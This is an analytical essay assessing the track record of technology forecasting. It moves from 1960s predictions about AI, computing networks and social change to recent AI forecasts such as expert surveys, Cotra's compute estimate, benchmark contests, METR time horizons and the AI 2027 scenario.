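Robotics proved hard for a similar reason. Michie pointed out that people underestimate the difficulty of walking and handling objects because everybody is a grandmaster at them. The Apollo computer could guide a spacecraft to the Moon using routines programmers had prepared for all the likely situations. A trip to the tobacconist would be harder for a machine, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. Simon's remark about jobs holds up rather well here, since he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work in rough, irregular surroundings.

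The early forecasters knew that machines could learn. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned to play far better than Samuel. The RAND automation panel's items included the factory production of computers "with motivation by 'education'", a cryptic phrase that suggests machines that people would teach as well as program. Researchers also experimented with neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units and learn by adjusting the connections. But in 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple versions of these networks had severe limits, and funding for them nearly disappeared. Michie considered the ability to draw general rules from examples central to intelligence, but thought it was the ability researchers understood least. The forecasters therefore got the date wrong and also failed to anticipate that most of the abilities they predicted would come from neural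 networks, which the field had largely set aside.

### Forecasts from brains and computing power

Good's forecasts relied less on hand-written rules. In 1962 he argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A much more expensive machine could then match a human baby, and one costing slightly more could match a baby Newton. People could educate this machine and ask it to design a better one, and science would then develop explosively. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $50 million to $5 billion.

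The emphasis on size and education looks perceptive now, but Good still did not forecast an accurate date. In 1970 he moved his forecast for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. His expected wait had grown from 16 years in 1962 to 24 years in 1970. Japan's experts made the same kind of postponement in their repeated surveys.

Moravec, who began writing about the subject in the 1970s, extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict when it would match the brain's estimated power. The collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three used this method. Its advantage is that it starts from a measured trend, which continued, but it cannot show when researchers will learn to use the extra power. Shannon had raised this objection in 1963, when he wrote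 that even someone with ten billion circuit elements would not know how to connect them to simulate a brain.

Shannon was probably the best forecaster of the group. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a machine in which many components worked together on a task and no single component had a simple function. This describes a modern neural network fairly well, although Shannon had a new type of computer in mind and today's networks run on digital computers. He called research on artificial nerve networks important in the long run but did not expect spectacular results within a decade or two. He also warned that forecasters who extend past trends cannot foresee "great and sudden mutations", and so predict faster trains instead of aeroplanes.

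### Dreyfus's criticism

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial criticism of early AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND that he later expanded into the book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that people understand ambiguous situations and notice what matters in them without following explicit rules, and that researchers had no good reason to expect their early successes on simple problems to lead to this ability.

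Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's report unconvincing, but after reading it concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers rarely replied to Dreyfus at the time, and when they did, they often misrepresented his argument.

Dreyfus stated his conclusion too broadly. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer running the kind of programs then in use. Digital computers can now interpret ambiguous sentences and recognise faces, though with programs that learned to do so from data. He also underestimated what search could achieve in chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to a program from MIT.

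It is unclear whether someone in the 1960s could have known that Dreyfus was more reliable than Simon. Muehlhauser guesses that anyone who studied the field for more than 40 hours would probably have come to agree with Shannon and Pierce, but that someone who spent fewer than 15 hours and talked mainly to optimists might have believed the optimists. He admits that he is guessing with hindsight. A reader at the time would also have had to distinguish Dreyfus from weaker critics, such as the librarian Mortimer Taube. In 1961 Taube argued that machine intelligence was incompatible with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal mathematics, but he never explained why the same objection would not apply to the human brain.

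## Kinds of change the forecasts missed

Simon, Minsky and Good described machines that did not yet exist, so later readers could check whether those machines had arrived. When no forecaster mentioned a technology, there is no forecast to check, and audits almost never count such omissions. Kott and Perconti recommended studying them as a major topic for future work. The following test, which is new to this report, makes a rough count of the omissions from Kahn and Wiener's 1967 lists.

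### A test for omissions

The test needs a list of important innovations compiled by people who were not thinking about old forecasts. In 2009, the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton and the television programme Nightly Business Report asked their audiences which innovations had most changed life in the previous thirty years. Eight judges at the school chose thirty from about 1,200 suggestions. Their criteria included whether an innovation solved a problem, improved the quality of life or created a new industry.

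All thirty existed in some form by 2000, but seven do not belong in the test, which leaves 23. Light-emitting diodes, solar cells, large wind turbines, biofuels, bar codes and cash machines were already in use when Kahn and Wiener's book appeared. Microfinance, or making very small loans to poor people, is not a technical innovation.

An innovation counts as clearly foreseen if any of Kahn and Wiener's three lists names the same device or capability, even if qualified by "perhaps". It counts as partly foreseen if an entry covers only part of it, describes a much broader category, or describes a different way to achieve the same purpose. Otherwise it counts as absent.

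| Verdict | Number | Innovations |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly foreseen | 4 | Personal computers, mobile phones, optical fibre, genetically modified plants |
| Partly foreseen | 8 | Internet and web, email, DNA testing and sequencing, office software, keyhole and robotic surgery, online shopping, digital photography, stents |
| Absent | 11 | Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), microprocessors, open-source software, liquid crystal displays, satellite navigation, media compression, online social networks, graphical user interfaces, radio tags, flash memory, drugs for AIDS |

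Kahn and Wiener clearly foresaw 17 per cent of the innovations and at least partly foresaw 52 per cent. Some of the verdicts are debatable. Personal computers count as clearly foreseen because one of their entries describes home computers that would "run" the household and communicate with the outside world. Kay thought Kahn and Wiener had only terminals in mind. If so, the verdict should be "partly". Email counts as partly foreseen because they expected instantaneous mail delivery, but by facsimile.

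The test has several weaknesses. It relies on a single judgement made with hindsight, whereas Albright's audit used eight judges. The audience of a business programme probably favoured computing and consumer products, and another panel would have chosen differently. Many of Kahn and Wiener's entries are so broad that partial matches are easy to find. But some of the absences are hardly failures of foresight. Microprocessors, liquid crystal displays, flash memory, media compression and graphical interfaces are mostly parts of larger products, and someone who predicts a pocket telephone need not describe its memory chip. Without those five, the share of absent innovations falls from 48 to 33 per cent.

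The result is too rough to support an exact omission rate. But even by the more generous count, Kahn and Wiener clearly named only four of the 18 innovations, although their forecasts had more than a hundred entries.

### Discoveries that nobody had made

Some technologies depend on scientific discoveries made after the forecast. In the early 1970s, for example, American biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and to copy it inside bacteria. They used enzymes that cut DNA at particular sequences, and researchers had isolated the first of these enzymes only around 1970. Nobody in 1967 could have predicted this technique by extending a trend.

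In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke used "failure of imagination" for cases where the vital facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster does not allow for them. In 1835, for example, the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Scientists soon did so with the spectroscope, which identifies elements by the light they give off or absorb. Clarke distinguished this from a "failure of nerve", in which people know the relevant facts but refuse to accept what follows from them.

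Clarke also drew up a table of expected and unexpected inventions. The expected ones include cars, flying machines, submarines and telephones, as well as immortality and teleportation, which nobody has achieved. The unexpected ones include X-rays, nuclear energy, photography and the transistor. The writer Kevin Kelly points out in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions* that Clarke classified each invention by asking whether great thinkers of the past would have understood it, rather than by searching old literature for early mentions. Archimedes or Leonardo da Vinci could have worked out how a helicopter flies, but a nuclear reactor would have baffled them. Kelly suggests that people expect an invention when they can picture it by analogy with something familiar, and that the most surprising ones use invisible forces.

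This is a reasonable account of X-rays, but the table measures how hard an invention is to explain, not how hard it is to predict. Clarke considered the electronic computer incomprehensible to anyone born before the twentieth century, yet in the same chapter he credited Charles Babbage with working out the principles of automatic computing in the nineteenth. The expected inventions are also a poor guide to what will arrive, because many are old wishes, including telepathy and the control of gravity, which were both on the RAND science panel's list.

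Clarke may also have exaggerated how hard nuclear energy was to foresee. He wrote that no scientist could have predicted the atomic bomb before the discovery of uranium fission, which he dated to 1939. But H. G. Wells had described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Szilard did not know which element would sustain one and could not have given a reliable date, but he knew what kind of discovery to look for.

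Forecasters in the 1960s also foresaw the uses of genetic engineering without foreseeing its methods. RAND's panel expected doctors to correct hereditary defects through molecular engineering by 2000, and Kahn and Wiener expected extensive genetic control of plants and animals. The forecast about crops was still correct, as companies were selling genetically modified crops by the mid-1990s. RAND's date for human treatment was also fairly close, although Mullins counted the forecast as wrong. By 2000, doctors had tried experimental gene therapy on children with inherited immune deficiencies, and European regulators approved the first gene therapy for a hereditary disease in 2012.

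Few of the technologies that the forecasts in the test missed depended on undiscovered science. The clearest exception is AIDS drugs, since doctors did not recognise the disease until 1981. But a chemist had already made the first effective one, AZT, in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment. MRI uses a magnetic effect that physicists had been measuring since the 1940s. Open-source software and online social networks needed no new science.

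### New uses of known parts

The web is the most important example of a new combination. Tim Berners-Lee made it public in 1991, joining linked documents to a computer network that had been growing for two decades. Kahn and Wiener had foreseen several of the parts, including home computers, shared computers billed by use, and library material sent over wires, but they did not foresee a network on which anyone could publish.

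Other people came closer. *Computer networks and the Internet* (Clark, Field and Richards, 2010) traces how ideas about networks developed. In 1945 the engineer Vannevar Bush imagined the Memex, a desk that would store a researcher's documents and the links between them. But each researcher would have a separate desk, so a colleague who wanted to see the links would have to come and sit at it. In 1962 Doug Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, wrote a 132-page report on how computers could improve human thinking. He discussed teams working together through computers only near the end, as a bonus that had not been easy to foresee.

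J. C. R. Licklider saw the possibilities of networks earlier than most. In his 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, he briefly imagined "thinking centers" connected to each other and to individual users by communication lines, perhaps 10 or 15 years later. Clark and colleagues mistakenly say that the paper does not mention networking. In April 1963, when he was running a computing programme at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), Licklider jokingly addressed a memo to the members of the "Intergalactic Computer Network".

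His fullest forecast came five years later, in *The Computer as a Communication Device*. Licklider and Taylor (1968) predicted online communities "not of common location, but of common interest", joined in a network of networks. People would use it for investment advice, encyclopedias and announcements of events that matched their interests. A program called an OLIVER would learn its owner's priorities and deal with minor matters. Licklider and Taylor also worried that the network would widen inequality if access were a privilege rather than a right.

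Licklider and Taylor had two kinds of evidence. About a thousand people were already sharing large computers at a few research centres, and the two men had noticed that these users were starting to form communities. The other evidence was a cost trend. They estimated that communicating by computer would cost about $16 an hour, roughly as much as travelling from Boston to Washington for a day's work. But processing and storage costs had at least halved every two years for two decades, and three more halvings would cut the processing cost from $5 an hour to about 63 cents. Transmission costs were falling much more slowly, which they thought could delay everything.

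The cost trend indicated when a network might become affordable, and existing users showed what people would do with it. Neither would have been enough alone. A forecaster with only the cost trend could have predicted cheaper payroll processing, the sort of task most computers did in 1968.

Licklider and Taylor's dates were too early. They thought that working networks might reach a critical size in as little as six years if everybody joined in, but the general public did not go online in large numbers until the 1990s. They also expected purely business trips to become rare. They had a stake in the forecast, since Taylor's office at ARPA was planning a network of 14 computers when the article appeared. Like RAND's space panel before the Moon landing, they knew what the government intended to build. Unlike the space effort, the network kept growing after the original programme ended.

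Paul Baran, a RAND engineer who helped invent the method the internet uses to send data, foresaw online shopping. According to Clark and colleagues, he recalled giving a talk in about December 1966 on marketing in the year 2000. In it, he described customers using their television sets to visit a virtual department store, choose the hardware section, find two drills and call up an independent review of both. Kahn and Wiener's entry on automated stores, published the following year, was much vaguer.

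Technical experts did not always have such foresight. Larry Roberts, who planned ARPA's network, wrote in 1967 that sending messages was "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers". Email became the network's main use soon after it was available. AT&T told Baran that his method would not work. As late as 1994, some members of a National Academies committee on the future of networking insisted that its report not identify the internet as the network of the future, because they expected telephone companies to replace it with a commercial design.

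An isolated success proves little because it is easy to find a past prediction of almost anything. One commenter on Muehlhauser's forum post *Futurism’s Track Record* pointed out that a 1946 story by Murray Leinster contains networked home computers and something like a search engine. Another replied that magazines had published so much science fiction that nearly any invention has a plausible match. Licklider's forecast is better evidence of foresight because he explained why he expected the network and what might hold it back.

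New combinations of technologies can also revive an old one. According to *What we got wrong*, an analysis by the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), forecasters expected moving walkways and aerial tramways to replace cars and underground trains in cities. Instead, satellite navigation and online payment made it practical to rent bicycles by the ride. Americans took 320,000 such rides in 2010 and 28 million in 2016.

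### Trends that stalled

Unlike a missed invention, a missed stall appears in an audit as a false alarm. For example, a forecaster who expected aircraft to keep getting faster would have wrongly predicted supersonic travel for ordinary passengers. Audits therefore detect many missed stalls but usually do not identify them as stalls.

The supersonic forecast was right about the engineering. Concorde first flew in 1969 and carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. But it used a lot of fuel, and its sonic boom largely confined it to routes over the sea. Bo Lundberg, the head of Sweden's aeronautical research institute, had warned in the early 1960s that the boom would make supersonic airliners a bad investment. He only needed to ask whether people would put up with the noise and whether enough passengers would pay, not to predict any change in aerodynamics.

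Space travel stalled because governments lost their reason to pay for it. In a 1999 foreword to *Profiles of the Future* (reproduced in Arsov, *Quotes*, 2025), Clarke admitted that he had never imagined people reaching the Moon and then abandoning it. EUISS attributes the failure of early plans for a lunar settlement to a lack of knowledge of the harsh conditions there. That may explain why a 1959 American plan to settle people on the Moon by 1967 failed, but it doesn't explain well why people stopped going after Apollo. By 1972 astronauts had visited six times, and engineers knew far more about the conditions than they had in 1959.

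Growth in energy use stalled mainly because of higher prices, though a few forecasters, such as Amory Lovins, expected it to slow. In each of these cases, a graph of past performance did not show what was about to change. It was more useful to ask who was paying for the trend and why they would keep paying.

Muehlhauser read many old predictions, though he did not survey them systematically, and formed the general impression that past futurists had been fairly good at judging what was technically feasible, often too optimistic about dates, and poor at telling which working inventions would make commercial sense. This fits the supersonic case well. It fits fusion power less well, because RAND's panel misjudged a technical problem rather than a market.

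### Social change and the effects of technology

Forecasters also missed changes in how people lived. EUISS says that no futurist anticipated women's role in the labour force, perhaps partly because most futurists were men. "No futurist" is probably too strong, but many forecasts of work got the direction of change wrong. In 1966 Time magazine confidently predicted that only 10 per cent of the population would work by the turn of the millennium. In the United States, the share of adults with jobs rose instead, largely because more women were employed.

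Kahn and Wiener made a less extreme mistake when they expected the rise in women's participation to stop. A 1983 article cited by EUISS went too far in the other direction. It extended the growth of 1960 to 1980 and projected that within fifteen years married American women aged 25 to 44 would be as likely to be in the labour force as married men, whose rate was 97.1 per cent. EUISS says that the women's rate levelled off at about 60 per cent in the early 1990s. That figure seems to cover married women of all ages, but the rate for younger wives did not come close to 97 per cent either.

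Concern for the environment was easier to see coming. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, on the damage done by pesticides, was a bestseller in 1962. Kahn and Wiener's list includes new techniques for preserving the environment, and even mentions rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. But they underestimated the strength of public concern, which contributed to the failure of some of their other forecasts. In 1970 some 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day, and the government created the Environmental Protection Agency. The next year, Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, partly because of its noise and possible effects on the atmosphere. Public opposition also helped to end plans for excavating with nuclear explosives.

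Some writers were better at noticing social trends. Rule Forty-Two's *Welcome to the Future* credits Alvin Toffler with pointing out in 1970 the growth of temporary work, the effects of divorce on families and the feeling of information overload. These changes were already under way, so Toffler's achievement was to recognise that they mattered.

The effects of a new technology are harder to predict than the technology itself, because the forecaster has to be right about both the technology and how people will respond to it. If a forecaster has a 50 per cent chance of being right about a device, and a 60 per cent chance of being right about its effects once it exists, the chance of being right about both is 30 per cent. According to Kelly, Clarke made a similar point when he said that anyone could imagine a horseless carriage but that it was hard to imagine the vast car parks and drive-through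 services.

The best evidence comes from *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which compares Americans' predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves. Expertise in the subject made no difference, and general technical expertise helped only weakly, if at all.

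A commenter on Muehlhauser's post used airships to explain why a technology's effects are hard to predict. Writers had discussed airships since the late seventeenth century, long before anyone could build one, and many expected them to capture cities or destroy navies. Whether an airship could do these things depended on details such as the strength of its frame and its resistance to the wind, which people could hardly have known in advance. Customers' reactions can be just as hard to predict. According to EUISS, the text message was a side feature that became an instant success, while Google's smart glasses failed.

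### What caused the errors

Relying too much on trends explains why forecasters missed the stalls in speed and energy. It also explains most of the failed forecasts about space and the 1983 projection of married women's work.

Other forecasts failed because they expected too much novelty. Kahn and Wiener included human hibernation, programmed dreams and undersea colonies in their 1967 forecasts because some expert considered them likely, although no measured trend pointed towards them. Research did not produce them. Weather control is a mixed case, since RAND's experts extrapolated from progress in an active field but also expected a breakthrough that the field had not yet made.

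Neither explanation works for the web, online social networks or recombinant DNA. Licklider trusted the falling cost of computing, as Kahn and Wiener did, but he came much closer to foreseeing the web because he had also seen what people did when they shared a computer. Too much trust in that trend therefore does not explain why Kahn and Wiener missed the web. The crucial tools for recombinant DNA did not exist yet. Kahn and Wiener trusted the trend in women's employment too little, as RAND's experts did with the trend in world population.

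A general rule to expect more continuity or more change would therefore not have helped forecasters much. Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of continuity and predictions of change. A forecaster in 1967 who distrusted every trend would have been right about aircraft but wrong about computers, and that distrust would not have led them to predict the web.

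## Forecasts of artificial intelligence from 2016 to 2026

Since 2016, AI forecasters have usually stated probabilities, named a measurable result and later checked it, which forecasters in the 1960s seldom did. But most forecasts that have come due looked only one to four years ahead. Forecasts that look decades ahead have not come due, so readers can check only their early milestones, their inputs and how far the forecasters have since changed their minds.

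### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts polled AI researchers in 2016 and then every year from 2022 to 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its survey methods. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says the questions hardly changed. In the main one, respondents estimate when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without major disruption. The organisers turn each person's answers into a curve of probability over time, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent.

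| Survey | Researchers who replied | Year with a 50 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The forecast date moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys, one taken before the release of ChatGPT and the other after. Japan's experts, by contrast, usually moved their dates later when asked again.

The researchers' answers also depended heavily on wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, gives 2047 as the date for machines that could do every task and 2116 as the date for machines that could do every occupation. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so it is hard to treat either date as a settled opinion.

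Researchers in the 2016 survey expected machines to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2024, which was about right, and to write high-school essays by 2026, which ChatGPT could do in 2022. Researchers' forecasts for mathematics were much less accurate. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow.

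### Cotra's estimate from computing needs

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked when a transformative AI system would become affordable to train. She started from the computing power of the brain, as Moravec had in his 1970s forecasts, but she also estimated the cost of training.

Cotra made several guesses at how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. One of the lowest was the amount a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the amount all animal brains performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹. She gave each guess a weight, then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed, and how much the largest projects would spend. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year was the weighted share of the guesses that a project could afford by then.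 It reached 50 per cent in about 2050.

Two years later Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world. It is too early to know whether either date is right, but the rate of algorithmic progress she had assumed now looks too slow. She had expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for training every two to three years. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 33,000. The faster rate is for predicting text and may not apply to the tasks a transformative system would have to do, but the difference is very large for a forecast that depends on when training becomes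 affordable.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would achieve on four benchmarks, or standard tests, as of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The third tested whether systems could recognize actions in videos, and the fourth whether they could classify images altered to fool them. The forecasters made their predictions on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities.

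Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. Forecasters had predicted a score of 12.7 per cent on MATH for June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3 per cent. They had predicted 57.1 per cent on MMLU, and the actual score was about 68 per cent. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was slightly faster than they expected on videos and slightly slower on altered images.

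The MATH forecast was too low because a single model, Google's Minerva, raised the record from about 7 per cent to 50.3 per cent on the day the forecasts came due. Judged a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high. The forecasters had not expected a score of just over 50 per cent until 2025.

Hypermind's website limited how widely people could spread their probabilities, which may explain part of the miss but cannot explain all of it. Steinhardt had paid another group of forecasters, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance of exceeding 50.3 per cent even by then. One commenter on Steinhardt's post thought the forecasters should have allowed for a jump, since hardly anyone had yet tried to do well on MATH. On an earlier test of language models, scores had risen from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year.

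Steinhardt then registered personal forecasts for June 2023, which did well. In Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of those forecasts and the MMLU result at the 66th. The public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Steinhardt had earlier suspected that AI researchers would do worse than professional forecasters, but now concluded that researchers could forecast well when they wrote down numbers and had some incentive to be right. Steinhardt acknowledged that two questions over one year are weak evidence for this.

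### The 2022 tournament and the expert panel

A larger test came from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its 2022 tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters", who had outstanding records on earlier questions, mostly about politics and economics. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. In the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, these are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what then happened in AI:

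| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' forecasts missed by more on all four outcomes. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four. The forecasters expected green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to advance much faster than these technologies did, so they were not cautious about technology in general. The specialists' median forecast for carbon removal in 2024 was 60 times too high.

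The institute now repeatedly asks a larger panel of experts the same kind of question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but only a 10 per cent chance of doing so by 2027. OpenAI published its solution in 2026. One surprise does not refute a 10 per cent forecast, and the panel was much closer than the researchers who had predicted 2054.

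The panel also underestimated progress on other questions. Todd, who joined it in August 2025, forecast that AI would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that can take mathematicians hours or days. Most of the panel expected a lower score. The score was already 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd had argued earlier in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was quite possible, so he had some reason to emphasise how much others had underestimated AI, but he also marked his own forecasts as too low.

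### Models trained to reason

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Developers do this with a form of reinforcement learning. They give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks. The model writes many long attempts, and the training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

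Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced o3, its next reasoning model, which scored 24 per cent on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2 per cent. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher figures.

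Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the final medians of all 421 respondents with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
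| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |

These are the best results of any group in this period, and the only clear overestimate is for software repair. But the respondents were an unusual group, recruited mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were also forecasting only one year ahead, and many had already seen o3.

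Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, described models that reason step by step and use more computation to answer. The website of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario he co-wrote, credits him with anticipating such models. Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, thought the 2021 scenario read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years.

(The remark is from *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten.) Most forecasters seem to have recognised the change only once it was under way. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would stay fast or return to its earlier rate, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the two.

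Some forecasts expected too much of reinforcement learning. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might let models handle eight-hour programming tasks by August 2025. Progress did speed up, by perhaps 50 per cent on Greenblatt's estimate, but there was no very large jump.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures around the time reasoning models appeared. Those measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, so Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

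### Extrapolating the time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, provides the trend that AI forecasters use most, which tracks the length of task that a model can complete. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

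In March 2025 Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) reported a horizon of about 50 minutes for the best models. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though they noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. A forecaster who rounded the horizon up to one hour and extended the seven-month trend by 20 months would have predicted roughly seven hours for November 2026, because 20 months is about 2.9 doublings and 2^2.9 is a little over 7.

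In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The table shows the forecasts that different doubling times would have produced from the same starting point.

| Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours |
| 4.2 months | 27 hours |
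| 3.6 months | 47 hours |

At face value, the old trend was too low by a factor of almost four. It would have reached 27 hours only around the end of 2027, so models were about 13 months ahead of it. That is far short of a jump as Grace defines it, which is at least ten years of progress at the old rate. Progress has instead followed a steeper trend, and the gap will keep growing for as long as that trend lasts.

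However, METR measured the 27 hours on a different set of tasks from the one it had used in 2025, which had become too easy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the old set had only 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and that by February Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated that model's horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR therefore added longer and harder tasks with answers it could check.

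A model's time horizon depends partly on which tasks METR uses. Two tasks that each take a person ten hours may differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system, for example because only one gives clear feedback. If the new tasks are harder for models than old tasks of the same length, the same model will have a shorter horizon on the new set, and the 27-hour figure understates progress along the old trend. If the new tasks are easier, the figure overstates it. Testing the same models on both sets would show which is the case, but this works only with models weak enough to fail a good share of the old tasks.

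In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after the 12-hour result, she thought this was much too low and guessed over 100 hours for the sort of tasks in METR's old set. The figure of 27 hours is closer to her January forecast, but it doesn't settle either one, because she was predicting results on the old kind of task.

The human times are uncertain too. METR averaged the times of the people who completed each task, and estimated a time for tasks nobody completed. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in these times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The acceleration is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, although the analyst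 could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Someone who had known this in March 2025 might have expected the trend to slow, because models had just passed the range where longer tasks were barely harder.

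### The AI 2027 scenario

Most of the forecasters discussed so far expected too little progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known exception. It describes AI systems taking over programming and then AI research, and reaching superhuman ability by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, compared its numbers for 2025 with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They scored each prediction by the pace of progress, so a quantity that took twice as long as predicted to reach its target would score 50 per cent. They estimated the overall pace at about 65 per cent, then raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026 as more data came in.

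The scenario predicted that a leading AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI did not reach that value until October. It also predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, when the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they combined the numbers. According to the AI Futures Project, seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within each category first. This gave about 65 per cent, while a plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent, so their choice made the scenario look worse.

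A pace below 100 per cent can also hide a growing error, because the scenario predicts accelerating progress. In early 2026 the time horizon for 80 per cent success was almost exactly on one version of the scenario's path, which reaches about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. Todd, writing in October, thought a horizon of around 6 hours was on track.

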